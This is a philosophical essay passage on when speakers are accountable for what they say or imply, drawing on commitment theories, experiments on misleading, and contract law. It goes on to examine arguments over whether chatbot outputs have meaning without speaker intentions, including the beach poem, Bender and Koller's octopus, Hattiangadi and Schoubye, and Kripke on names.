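On Strawson's account, we blame people as participants in a relationship with us who owe us a certain regard, not merely as causes of something bad. That is why we naturally address blame to a person. We expect the engineer to accept it, dispute it or offer an excuse, which we cannot expect of the parrot or the gauge. Even when she says "It was a slip of the tongue," she is answering for her words.

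### Accountable because she meant it

Philosophers disagree about why the engineer is accountable in the ordinary case. In the tradition that began with Grice, the explanation starts with her intentions. She openly intended the council to believe that the bridge was safe, so she gave them her assurance, and she is accountable because she gave it.

Buchanan and Schiller defend a version of this view in *Meaning and Responsibility*. They hold that a speaker commits herself to a claim if and only if, by her utterance, she represents herself as believing it. To do this, she must speak in order to give her audience evidence that she believes the claim, and she must think the evidence will enable them to infer that she does. Speech that merely happens to reveal a belief does not meet this standard. An employee who asks for a raise may know that her trembling voice shows she expects a refusal, but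 she hasn't committed herself to the claim that she will be refused, because she does not speak in order to show that she expects it.

This explains why we hold speakers responsible for less than the literal content of their words. Taken literally, "Marfa is 529 miles from Taos" implies that the distance is not 529.324 miles. But nobody would blame a speaker if it were, because in ordinary conversation she couldn't expect anyone to infer that she had such a precise belief. Similarly, someone who says that a man with a paper cut isn't going to die has not claimed that he is immortal. And when the engineer says that the bridge is safe, she isn't committed to the claim that it would survive a meteorite.

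We also hold speakers responsible for more than they literally say. In one of Buchanan and Schiller's examples, a speaker is asked whether Carla can lay an egg and replies, "Carla is a pug." Her reply commits her to the claims that Carla can't lay eggs and that pugs can't. Grice called what a speaker conveys without saying it an implicature. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hearers work out implicatures by assuming that the speaker is cooperating and that her answer is relevant. If a councillor asks whether the bridge is safe and the engineer replies, "I drove my children across it this morning," she has implied that it is.

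A speaker can be committed in this way without having all the intentions that Grice requires for meaning something. Buchanan and Schiller imagine an uncle who declares that none of the Beatles could read music. This commits him to the claim that Ringo could not read music, even though his listeners could understand him without thinking of Ringo. They leave open whether he also meant, in Grice's sense, that Ringo could not.

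The view has a problem when a speaker's intention differs from what her hearers reasonably take it to be. Suppose the council asks the engineer about the Mill Street bridge, but she mishears and thinks they mean the one at Station Road. She answers, "It's safe," and the Mill Street bridge collapses. Buchanan and Schiller discuss a similar case, in which Rosa tells Oscar "It's here" and means his parcel. They argue that if he had just asked about a car, he would be justified in thinking she meant the car, but his question would not change what she meant. By this reasoning, the engineer committed herself only to the safety of the Station Road bridge, so the collapse at Mill Street did not break her commitment.

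The council would hardly be satisfied with that answer. Buchanan and Schiller do accept that we can be accountable for the obviously foreseeable consequences of our words even if we did not intend them, as when someone uses a well-known slur without wanting to insult anyone. That might cover an engineer who wasn't listening properly. But then we would hold her accountable for what she should have foreseen, and her intention to talk about Station Road would be at most an excuse.

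### Accountable because she said it

The alternative is to explain accountability without starting from the speaker's mind. In *Fallacies* (1970), the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin described conversation as a game in which each participant has a "commitment store", a list of the statements she has accepted so far. When the engineer says "The bridge is safe," the statement goes on her list whether or not she believes it. In one of Hamblin's games, if a councillor asks why she accepts the statement, she must support it or withdraw it. The statement also goes on the councillor's list unless he objects. Everyone can keep track of these lists without knowing what anyone believes.

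The American philosopher Robert Brandom made commitments of this kind the basis of a whole theory of language. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he built on Sellars's idea that what a word means depends on its role in a language. Brandom proposed that speakers keep score on each other by tracking their commitments and entitlements. A commitment is a claim that a speaker is bound to defend or withdraw, and an entitlement is her right to make it. A councillor who keeps score on the engineer might do so as follows:

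1. When she says that the bridge is safe, he counts her as committed to this. He also counts her as committed to what follows from it, for example that a bus can cross, even if she has never thought about buses.
2. He treats her as entitled to the claim, unless he has grounds to challenge it. If he does challenge her, she can cite her inspection or refer him to another expert.
3. While she is entitled to it, he may repeat the claim himself. If anyone asks him how he knows, he can send them to her.
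4. If she adds that the main cables have rusted through, he notes that she can't be entitled to both claims and waits for her to give one of them up.

When the bridge collapses, the councillor stops treating the engineer as entitled to her claim that it is safe, and she has to withdraw it. He can also ask what entitled her to make it, because he repeated it on her authority. For Brandom, to assert something is to become accountable in this way, so the engineer does not first mean that the bridge is safe and then become accountable as a result.

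Brandom's scorekeepers work out what follows from a claim partly from their own beliefs, so they may find consequences that the speaker would not recognise. Suppose everyone thinks that the Mill Street bridge is the oldest in the county. A councillor who hears the engineer call it safe may conclude that the oldest bridge in the county is safe. But if historians then discovered an older one, the engineer would have nothing to retract. Buchanan and Schiller use a similar test. Someone who says that the 44th president is coming to Albuquerque would not have to take it back if the president turned out never to have legally married Michelle Obama, even if everyone present thinks of him as her husband. Brandom can reply that the councillor is describing, in his own terms, which bridge the engineer made a claim about, and that she need not accept his description.

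Promising is the clearest case in which words bind a speaker. The German philosopher Adolf Reinach analysed it in *The A Priori Foundations of Civil Law* (1913). He classed promises with commands and requests as social acts, which a speaker can complete only if the person addressed takes them in. If the engineer silently decides to inspect the bridge again on Friday, she can change her mind without wronging anyone. But if she promises the mayor that she will, and he hears her, he gains a claim on her and she gains an obligation. He can release her from that obligation, but she can't end it by changing her mind.

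Reinach thought that a promise does more than report an intention, since a report would not give the mayor any claim. But he held that a genuine promise presupposes an intention to do what one promises, and he regarded an insincere promise as a mere shadow of a real one. In practice, we hold insincere promisers to their word as firmly as sincere ones. The engineer could not excuse herself on Saturday by saying she had never intended to come.

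Speakers commit themselves by what they say only if they are taking part in the practice of making claims and giving reasons for them, and only an agent can do that. Brandom argued that a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red is not claiming anything, because it does not know what follows from "That's red" or what would count against it. The sleeping engineer does know what follows from "The bridge is safe", but she isn't exercising that knowledge as she murmurs it. Hearers must also assume that a speaker is broadly rational, or they could not tell which claims to hold her to. Donald Davidson developed this point into his principle of charity.

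Commitment theories therefore still presume that speakers are agents, but they drop the requirement that each commitment come from a particular intention. This helps explain the case of the engineer who misheard the question. Because she was taking part in the conversation, her answer committed her to the safety of the bridge the council had asked about, and she has to withdraw that answer.

### Experiments on false statements and false implications

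On both theories, the engineer can be accountable for what she implies as well as for what she says, but neither settles whether people hold her to both equally strictly. Hall and Mazzarella (2023) report wide agreement among philosophers and linguists that speakers are more responsible for what they say than for what they imply. One explanation they mention is that hearers have to infer an implicature, and so share the responsibility for it. If so, an engineer who only mentions driving her children across the bridge would be less accountable than one who says it is safe.

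Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Saying, presupposing and implicating* with 291 people recruited online, who each read one short story. In one story, the reader is a supervisor who wants to know why a projector is missing from a conference room. Adam replies that Louis removed it and it is at the central office. Joe replies only that Louis gave a presentation at the central office the day before. It then turns out that the projector had been misplaced and Louis had used a different one. Participants chose whether Adam or Joe should get a demeaning assignment, which measured punishment, and which of them they would ask for advice about kindergartens, which measured trust.

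The main analysis of such pairs included 41 people who agreed that the speaker in Joe's position had meant the false claim. Thirty of them (73%) trusted him over the speaker who had stated it. Twenty-six (63%) gave the demeaning assignment to the speaker who had stated it, but that difference could easily be due to chance. When the experiment was repeated with 50 people, 35 trusted the speaker who had implied the falsehood, and the group split evenly over which speaker to punish. Speakers who took the falsehood for granted, by saying "It was Louis who removed the projector", fared no better than those who stated it outright.

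A simple reason to trust Joe more is that Louis *had* given a presentation, so what Joe said was true. Adam falsely claimed to know where the projector was, whereas Joe stated a fact and let his supervisor draw the wrong conclusion. Participants also had to choose one of the two men, so even a slight preference would show up as a clear majority.

In this part of the first experiment, the main analysis left out 63 participants who denied that the speaker had meant the false claim or were unsure. Of these, 12 punished him, compared with 15 of the 41 who thought he had meant it. Mazzarella and colleagues did not design the study for this comparison, and the numbers are small, but they fit the idea that people blame a speaker more if they think he meant what he conveyed.

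When a speaker deceives someone deliberately, it seems to matter little whether he states the falsehood or implies it. In an example from Wiegmann's *Is lying morally different from misleading?*, Dennis wants to keep an annoying friend away from a party he is going to. He can lie and tell her "No, I'm not going," or he can mislead her by saying "I have to work," which is true. Across ten such pairs of cases, Wiegmann's 761 participants judged the lie and the misleading answer about equally bad morally, and expected them to damage trust about equally. The results were largely the same whether participants judged the two versions side by side or separately. Still, when asked how they would deceive someone if they had to, a clear majority preferred to mislead.

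How much the hearer relies on the speaker may also matter. *Commitment and communication* (Bonalumi, Scott-Phillips and colleagues, 2020) reports three studies of broken promises. In a story from the first study, with 255 participants, Alexis is going away for three weeks and tells Bonnie that her plants need water every four or five days. For one group of readers, Bonnie replies, "No problem, I will water them." For another, she adds "every four days". In both versions, Bonnie comes only once. A third group read the explicit promise, but the plants needed water only once, so Alexis didn't need the other visits Bonnie had promised.

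Participants were less willing to rely on the speaker in future when the hearer had needed her to keep the promise. Whether she had spelled the promise out made no significant difference. The second study, with 294 participants, found the same for promises the speaker had only implied. For example, a guest at a party where everyone has to bring food says "Sure, I'll be there!" and brings nothing. But people were somewhat more likely to say the speaker had broken a promise if the promise was explicit.

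The third study, which used video clips and comic strips with 310 participants, gave mixed results. In a story about an unattended laptop, the three versions did not differ significantly in how far people would rely on the speaker in future. In a story about umbrellas, people thought an apology more necessary after an explicit promise than after an implied one. Together, these studies make it doubtful that explicit words always bind a speaker more tightly, but they do not show that explicitness never matters. In the related paper *Perceiving commitments*, Bonalumi, Michael and Heintz suggest that people may see a commitment even where nobody has promised anything, if one person has led another to rely on her and both of them know it.

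Courts are sometimes stricter about exact words. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer had asked Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He answered that his company had one in Zürich for about six months. This was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never had one himself. The United States Supreme Court held that this was not perjury. *What counts as a lie in and out of the courtroom?* found some evidence that a courtroom setting makes people take words more literally. But Izabela Skoczeń surveyed 630 people about perjury and found that they held a speaker responsible even for content they had earlier judged that she had not communicated.

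Skoczeń treats such judgements as inconsistent, which they would be if a speaker were responsible only for what she meant to get across. If she is also responsible for what her words reasonably suggest, people might consistently say she did not communicate something but should still answer for it. However, Morency, Oswald and de Saussure, in *Explicitness, implicitness and commitment attribution*, distinguish what a speaker is actually committed to from the commitments that hearers attribute to her. These experiments measure only what people attribute, and people can be too harsh or too lenient.

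### The objective test in contract law

In contract law, when a person's words do not match their intentions, courts in England and the United States generally apply an objective test. They ask what a reasonable person in the other party's position would have understood, not what the speaker privately had in mind. The classic English statement of the test comes from *Smith v Hughes* (1871), in which a seller delivered new oats to a buyer who said he had thought he was getting old ones. Mr Justice Blackburn explained that if a man behaves so that a reasonable person would believe he is agreeing to the other side's terms, and the other side makes the contract in that belief, he is bound as if he had intended to agree.

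In the Virginia case *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), A. H. Zehmer used the back of a restaurant bill to write out an agreement to sell his farm for $50,000. He later said that he had been joking. The court made him and his wife sell because the buyer had reasonably taken the offer seriously and Zehmer had kept any different intention to himself.

The test protects only hearers whose understanding was reasonable. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), sellers offered hare skins at a price per pound when they meant the same price per skin, which would have made the skins about two thirds cheaper. The buyer could not enforce the deal, because he must have known that the offer was a mistake. If our engineer offers to inspect a bridge for £8,000 when she meant to type £9,000, and the council accepts in good faith, she will probably have to do it for £8,000. If she types £90, the council cannot hold her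 to it, because the mistake would be obvious.

Similar reasoning can apply to people who have no contract with the speaker. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency relied on a bank's favourable report about one of the bank's customers and lost money when that customer failed. The House of Lords held that a person who gives careless advice can be liable to those who reasonably rely on it, if she has taken responsibility for it. The bank was not liable because it had given its report "without responsibility". An engineer could at least sometimes protect herself in much the same way by adding that she has only looked at the bridge from the road.

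The objective test can make a person accountable for something she did not mean, but applying it still presumes that she is an agent. A reasonable person would not take a sleeper's murmur or an actor's line as an offer, and the law generally lets someone escape a contract she made under duress. The presumption mostly concerns how she appears to the hearer. She has to appear to be an agent who is agreeing to something, and sometimes that is enough to bind her. In English law, even a person who was too ill to understand a contract is generally bound by it if the other party had no reason to suspect this.

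Legal accountability also differs from moral blame. In *Does It Matter What People Lie About?*, Jung, Krebs and Leszczyńska asked 832 German students and 885 people in Germany, Italy and the United States about common lies in negotiations. Participants were generally more likely to call a lie immoral than to think it should let the other side cancel the contract.

### What each demand requires

The four demands on the engineer therefore presume different things, and the demand for compensation presumes the least. Her words must have reasonably conveyed that the bridge was safe, people must have relied on them, and there must be a good reason to make her bear the loss. She need not have meant what people took her to mean, and somebody else, such as her employer, may have to pay.

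To ask a speaker for reasons or a retraction, we must presume that she can understand what she said and respond to objections. We need not presume that she intended exactly what her hearers understood, since someone who misspoke or misheard can still correct herself. The communicative presumption is our usual reason for treating the claim as hers, but she can rebut it by showing that she was reading somebody else's report.

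Blame and the demand for an apology require the most of the person they address. She must have been able to show more regard for other people, and she must be able to recognise that she failed to. The engineer's state of mind matters a great deal here. If she knew that the cables had rusted through, she lied, and the council can resent it. If she skipped the inspection, she was careless with other people's lives. If she did everything a good engineer would have done and the bridge fell anyway, she owes the council an explanation and a retraction, but she has not wronged them.

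## The view that language without intentions has no meaning

The demands on the engineer all assume that "The bridge is safe" makes a claim about a bridge. Some literary theorists and philosophers think that a chatbot's sentences make no claims, because nobody intends anything by them. This goes further than denying that the chatbot means what it says. If this view is right, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is neither true nor false when a chatbot prints it.

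### The poem on the beach

In *Against Theory*, Knapp and Michaels (1982) asked readers to imagine walking on a beach and coming across marks in the sand that spell out the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal". You read it without wondering who wrote it. Then a wave washes up and leaves the second stanza below the first.

You now need to explain the marks. You might decide that somebody is writing, perhaps the sea itself or Wordsworth's ghost, or that erosion made them. The literary critics Knapp and Michaels argued that if you settle on erosion, you will no longer think you are looking at a poem, or even at words, but only at marks that resemble words, as a cloud can resemble a camel. At the end of the story, a submarine surfaces and people in lab coats climb out. One looks at the beach through binoculars and shouts that it worked. You can now treat the marks as words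 again, although their shapes haven't changed.

Knapp and Michaels concluded that a text means just what its author intended. They also asked whether computers can speak, in a passage quoted in *Against Theory, now with bots!* (Siraganian, 2021). Since they thought there was no language without intentions, they held that "the only real issue is whether computers are capable of intentions". The wave poem alone therefore doesn't show that a chatbot's output is meaningless.

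Siraganian uses the case to argue against two legal scholars, Ronald Collins and David Skover. In *Robotica* (2018), they argued that the American constitution should protect computer output as free speech even if nobody intends anything by it, because its recipients find it meaningful. In their version of the story, a walker at a time of political unrest sees a peace symbol made by the tide. Siraganian replies that mistaking an accident for a sign doesn't make it one. She concludes that what Siri or Alexa produces can be useful without being language.

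The critic Toril Moi objected that we immediately recognise the words in the sand as words, and asked how she was supposed to turn them back into mere marks. Siraganian answers that by reading them, Moi has already taken them to be intended. People may well read this way, but a reader's assumption that somebody wrote the poem doesn't show that it would be meaningless if nobody had.

Chatbots also differ from waves in that they reliably produce relevant English, because their developers trained them on what people wrote. A wave would leave a poem only by an extraordinary coincidence, and nobody would expect the next wave to answer a question about it. Knapp and Michaels would still count what chatbots do as a mechanical process without intentions. But perhaps we think the wave's marks mean nothing because they are a coincidence, rather than because nobody intended them.

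Other critics doubt that intention determines meaning even for human authors. Bewes, in *What if?*, accepts that an author's intentions contribute to what a work means but denies that they determine it. He cites Toni Morrison's argument that the history of African Americans can be read in Poe and Hemingway, whatever those writers intended. Bewes also notes how broad the idea of intention has become. One supporter of Knapp and Michaels allows that intention need not be an event in the artist's mind and that purposiveness within the work would count. By that standard, a chatbot's answer might also count as intended, because it is organised to fit a question.

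The wave poem came up again with the arrival of chatbots, notably in *Again Theory* (2023), an online forum from Critical Inquiry. Some literary theorists start from the older idea that signs get their meaning from their relations to other signs. Leif Weatherby combines this idea with information theory, as Crooked Timber's *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author* (2025) explains. In *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things*, Bunz (2026) accepts that language models calculate meaning but argues that this calculation has a fundamentally different place in our world, even where the results look alike.

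### The octopus and the parrot

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller brought a related view into computer science in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), whose title refers to natural language understanding. They defined meaning as a relation *M* between the set *E* of expressions and the set *I* of communicative intents:

*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

A pair (*e*, *i*) belongs to *M* if people can use the expression *e* to convey the intent *i*. For example, a speaker can say "It's cold in here" to report the temperature or to convey a wish that someone would close the window. Understanding the expression means working out the right *i* from *e*. Bender and Koller held that communicative intents are about things outside language, such as the window. They argued that a system trained only on the form of language, meaning its marks or sounds, cannot learn *M*, because the intents are not in its data.

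They illustrated this with a story about an octopus:

1. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable.
2. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies.
3. The octopus cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. This works for small talk, because it can produce the kinds of things B used to say.
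4. A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks how it went. The octopus doesn't know what ropes or coconuts are. It can get away with "Cool idea!" but has nothing useful to report.
5. A bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. The octopus cannot help.

Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it gave no useful advice. Chatbots today can explain how to build a catapult and what to do about a bear, partly because they have a much larger record to learn from than the octopus, which had only overheard two people chatting. The story is therefore no longer a good guide to what a system trained on text can do. Such a system might still not know what a coconut is, since the Chinese room showed that good answers don't settle what a system understands.

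A year later, Bender and three colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot", because it strings words together by their probabilities without reference to meaning. They argued that the illusion of meaning in its text comes from how we read. Even when a writer is far away, we form an idea of what she knows and what she wants us to believe. We do the same with a model's text, so we assume that someone is accountable for it.

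Some machines do convey the intentions of people. In *Meaning making with artificial agents*, Bender (2024) points out that a "No parking" sign represents the communicative intent of whoever put it up. A calculator probably represents a group's intent to provide accurate answers, and a flight-booking program can have the limited intent of finding out where you want to go. By contrast, she suggests that text generators are at most meant to be engaging or plausible, without any commitment to the content. She asks which person or organisation would want to be accountable for content they don't control.

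The 2021 paper defined a language model as a system trained on string prediction, but developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, for example by running the code a model writes and rewarding it if the code works. Bender and Koller conceded that tests showing what a program should do would give a learner "partial grounding", or some access to meaning beyond form. In *polly wants a better argument*, the blogger segyges argues that current models have access to meaning by this criterion. On this account, defenders of the parrot argument can keep the 2021 definition only if they accept that it no longer covers the leading systems.

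That is a good objection to the claim that language models learn only from form. But a model that has learnt what a line of code does may still not intend to tell anyone anything, so the objection doesn't show that its sentences satisfy Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. Some critics of AI have also changed how they describe these systems. Cybernetic Forests' *on flocks*, for example, calls systems of several agents, such as Claude Code, "stochastic flocks" instead of parrots.

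### Why an expression might need a speaker's intention

The most detailed recent case for the view is a philosophical one that does not depend on chatbots giving bad answers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue from two premises:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and other attitudes.
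2. Language models don't have these attitudes.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguous words. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally take her to be talking about the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most of us to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, "bat" refers to the animal because that is what she intended, even though the circumstances favour the other reading. If she couldn't tell which kind of bat it was, it would be odd for her to say the sentence.

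Sometimes another speaker's intention determines what an ambiguous word means. If Sita overhears the sentence without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, she can still report that someone said a bat was stuck in the window, and what she reports depends on what that speaker intended.

Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," the most natural reading is that Maya was wearing her own glasses. But if we know that Sita can't see far without her red glasses, we may take "she" to be Sita. Either woman could also be wearing the other's glasses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think only the speaker's intention could determine whom "she" refers to. On their view, a chatbot's pronouns would need an intention here even if they could only refer back to someone already mentioned, because both women have been mentioned.

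These examples don't show that a sentence without any ambiguity needs an intention too. For this, Hattiangadi and Schoubye offer a more general argument:

1. Marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves. The same string could belong to infinitely many possible languages.
2. Conventions give words their meanings, and these conventions are arbitrary and vary between communities. In Canadian English a boot is something you wear, but in Britain it can also be the storage space at the back of a car.
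3. When somebody says "There is something in the boot," something therefore has to determine which conventions apply. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the speaker's intention does this.

A speaker can't simply choose what her words mean. Sita can't use "boot" to mean the trunk of a car when talking to Canadians in Toronto, because she has no reason to expect them to recognise that she intends that meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that she needs some belief about what the word means in the language, an intention to express a claim with it, and some belief about how others will understand it.

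Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that the attitudes can be implicit, so the requirement doesn't exclude a small child who uses words correctly without having the concept of a convention. If Sita thinks that a flying mammal is stuck in the window, and this thought explains why she says "A bat is stuck in the window," she has the right intention. She doesn't need to think about her intention or be able to describe it.

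### Why language models might lack the intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models lack even implicit intentions of this kind. Models receive text as tokens, which need not match the smallest meaningful parts of words, and "bat" gets the same numerical code whether the text is about animals or cricket. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, could just as well process proteins or the brain activity of a fish. The two infer that nothing in the model indicates that its numbers stand for language. They add that because the model is trained to predict tokens, any beliefs it has would be about tokens.

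The point about "bat" holds only for the numbers assigned to a token when it enters the network. In later layers, the activations for "bat" can differ between "The cave was home to a bat" and "The cricketer picked up her bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that this difference still doesn't determine what the activations represent, because we can interpret any set of numbers in many ways. But the same is true of patterns of brain activity. What a trained model represents must depend partly on how its activations are connected to the world and to what the model does, and we can't find that out just by noting that the numbers could have stood for something else.

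The argument from training is weak for a reason we met earlier: a system may do more than its training objective mentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument from sampling is better. When someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers that the F train goes near the university and chooses words to express this. She could have given the same directions in other words. A model samples from many possible tokens, and the one it picks affects everything after it, so it may give inconsistent answers to the same question on different occasions. When it does, it is hard to say that a particular belief explains the answer. But the argument barely applies to questions that a model answers the same way every time, as it may when asked for the capital of Spain.

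By Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own standard, a model wouldn't need to be conscious of an intention or able to report one. If researchers found internal states that both represent flying mammals and explain why the model prints "bat", that would be substantial evidence against their second premise. The dispute is therefore partly empirical, much as Knapp and Michaels said.

Lisa Titus, in *Does ChatGPT Have Semantic Understanding?* (2024), also thinks that apparently meaningful behaviour can mislead us. She argues that such behaviour isn't good evidence that a system understands anything, because statistics about which words occur together can explain it. Her argument is about the system, so one could accept it and still hold that the sentences the system prints are true or false.

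### Could a chatbot borrow its meanings?

Some philosophers reply that a chatbot can inherit the reference of its words from earlier speakers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that we can refer to things we know almost nothing about, but they agree with Kripke that borrowing a name requires an intention. For example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark isn't using it to talk about the emperor. They add that even a general intention to speak like everyone else wouldn't settle which kind of bat a speaker meant.

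They also discuss the proposal that a name refers to whatever was the main source of the information a model associates with it. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer were the main source of a model's information about the name, a chatbot that used the name when telling a different Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. This is a good objection if a name must refer to the same person every time the model uses it, but the proposal can avoid it by letting the reference depend partly on the conversation.

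Another reply starts from words like "and", which don't name anything. On one theory, "and" means what it does because we infer "A and B" from A together with B, and can infer A or B from "A and B". A model that makes these inferences would then mean *and* by "and". Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical circuit can have the same structure, if it gives a high voltage only when both inputs are high. They hold that the structure amounts to "and" only if it joins claims that can be true or false, and that a model's sentences make no such claims. But this answer relies on their main argument, so it can't persuade someone who doubts that argument.

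Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare language models with photocopiers. A copy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the machine that made it has no intentions. Perhaps a model's output similarly gets its meaning from the text in its training data. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the photocopy is meaningful, but only because it preserves a text that Carson wrote with certain intentions. A photograph of marks that an ant left in the sand would mean no more than the marks did.

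Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a model is sensitive to whether text is intelligible, and so tends to preserve meaning. To test this, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community that writes exactly the same texts as we do but means very different things by them. A model trained on those texts would be the same, so they conclude that it responds to statistical patterns and not to intelligibility. However, a photocopier would also produce the same copies in both communities, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning. The test is also unfair because it holds the texts fixed, and it is through the texts that meaning could affect a model. By the same reasoning, a thermostat doesn't respond to the temperature of a room, since it would behave identically in a colder room if its sensor gave the same reading.

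The more serious difference between a model and a photocopier is that a model writes new sentences. No one wrote Klein's list of summer camps before GPT-5 produced it, so the list as a whole could not preserve the meaning of an earlier text. Defenders of borrowed meaning have to explain how old words get their meanings in new combinations that no speaker put together.

### Ersatz meaning

If chatbot output is meaningless, we need to explain why people can learn so much from it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling through sand accidentally leaves a trail that looks like "A bat is stuck in the window." A reader called Sita might know that an ant made the trail and still find herself reading it. She effectively pretends that a competent English speaker wrote it, and "bat" will mean an animal or a cricket bat to her depending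 on which comes to mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning a reader gives to marks through this pretence *ersatz meaning*.

They think the same thing happens with chatbots. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot answers "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." On their view, nothing determines what "bat" means here. But only the animal reading makes the answer relevant to her question, and the other reading would make it obviously false. She therefore does well to read the sentence as being about animals, and may learn something true. If the speaker were human, she would try to work out what he intended, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that with a chatbot she should choose the interpretation most likely to give her knowledge or other benefits.

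Gary Ostertag's *Meaning by Courtesy* (2023) describes the content of texts generated by language models as an illusion. Its title suggests that readers grant meaning to these texts as a courtesy, much as they supply ersatz meaning on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account.

This explains how a meaningless string can be useful. But if a chatbot asserts nothing, we can't learn from it by taking its word for anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave open how else we learn from it, and whether a user who wrongly believes the chatbot is asserting something is still justified in relying on it.

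### Meaningless or only indeterminate?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye sometimes say that there is no fact of the matter about what "bat" means in a chatbot's answer, and sometimes that the answer is meaningless. These are different claims, because a sentence that could mean either of two things doesn't necessarily mean nothing. Suppose "A bat is stuck in the window" could be about an animal or a cricket bat. If the window is empty, the sentence is false on both readings, and we can reasonably call it false without choosing between them. If an animal and a cricket bat are both stuck there, it is true on both readings.

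The examples of "bat" and the red glasses therefore support at most the claim that some chatbot sentences are indeterminate. To show that all of them are meaningless, Hattiangadi and Schoubye need the general argument that without an intention, nothing makes a string a sentence of English. The string would then have infinitely many possible readings, rather than two, and most would come from languages nobody has ever spoken.

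The weakest step in that argument is the claim that only an intention could select the conventions. Sita's mistake about the cricket bat shows that a speaker's intention can override what the circumstances suggest, but not that the circumstances settle nothing when there is no intention. A will determines who gets a person's house, even if everybody expected a different heir, but if she doesn't leave one, the law has default rules for who gets it. Words might have similar defaults. When a British driver asks a chatbot where to put a suitcase and it prints "in the boot", the conversation seems enough to determine which kind of boot is relevant.

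Hattiangadi and Schoubye come close to allowing this. They say that a model's sentence about somebody being "tall" is indeterminate unless it is "piggy-backing" on an earlier prompt from the user. But chatbots nearly always respond to a prompt, and the person who wrote it had intentions. If a user's question about flying mammals can fix what "bat" means in the reply, many of their examples don't apply to ordinary conversations with chatbots. They could answer that a reply can take its meaning from a prompt only if the model intends to continue the user's topic. They would then have to show that the model lacks this intention, even though it keeps to the topic very reliably.

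### Errors that are not false

On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, a chatbot that prints "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" has not said anything false, because it has made no claim. For the same reason, it also isn't right when it prints "Madrid is the capital of Spain." They can still distinguish good output from bad, because they describe what people call hallucinations as sentences that are false "on their most natural interpretation". So when a user complains that the chatbot got the capital wrong, we can take her to mean that the natural reading of its output is false.

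Bender could instead answer that when she writes that New York City's chatbot gave out "false information" about the law, she means that the conventional meaning of its sentences was false. She says that knowing the language is enough to work out what a sentence conventionally means. But this answer gives up the strongest form of the view, because it allows a sentence to have a meaning even if the system that produced it had no communicative intent.

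Hattiangadi and Schoubye's translation works well for simple mistakes, but it has an awkward consequence. Suppose a child reads an answer saying that a bat is a mammal that can fly, and concludes that cricket bats are mammals. We would say she has misunderstood the answer, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye say this would not strictly be a misunderstanding, because there was no intention for her to get wrong. They can say only that she chose an unhelpful interpretation.

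Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain why the natural interpretation should be our standard. If we interpret a chatbot only to gain true beliefs, we might read "Barcelona" as a name for Madrid whenever that would make the output true. They could reply that a user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell when to do this, and will learn more if she always reads the words as ordinary English. That policy is sensible, but it works because chatbots use words in keeping with the conventions of English, and the user can rely on those conventions without knowing anything about the chatbot's intentions.

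## The view that words keep their meaning whatever produces them

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that a string of letters means something only if whoever produced it had certain intentions. Other philosophers reply that words already have meanings when a speaker starts using them, and that a chatbot can use words with those meanings too. Most of them start from a theory, developed around 1970, of how names come to stand for people.

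### How a name reaches someone who knows almost nothing

It is natural to think that a name refers to whoever fits what its user believes about the bearer. In the lectures published as *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke argued that it refers instead to whoever stands at the start of the chain of speakers through which the user got the name. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give an example that we can trace from the beginning:

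1. In 1858, an Italian couple name their new son Giuseppe Peano. Kripke called the event that first attaches a name to someone a baptism, whether or not there is a ceremony.
2. People who know Peano mention him to people who don't. He becomes a mathematician, and the name spreads through lectures and books.
3. Long after his death, somebody writes an article that consists of one sentence: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." This is false, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved it.
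4. Luke, who is taking a logic class and has never heard of Peano, reads the article. He texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete."

Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is false of Peano and true of Gödel. His text is still about Peano, and it is false. If the name referred to whoever fitted that belief, the text would be about Gödel and would be true. Luke can therefore refer to Peano even though he could not tell him apart from Gödel.

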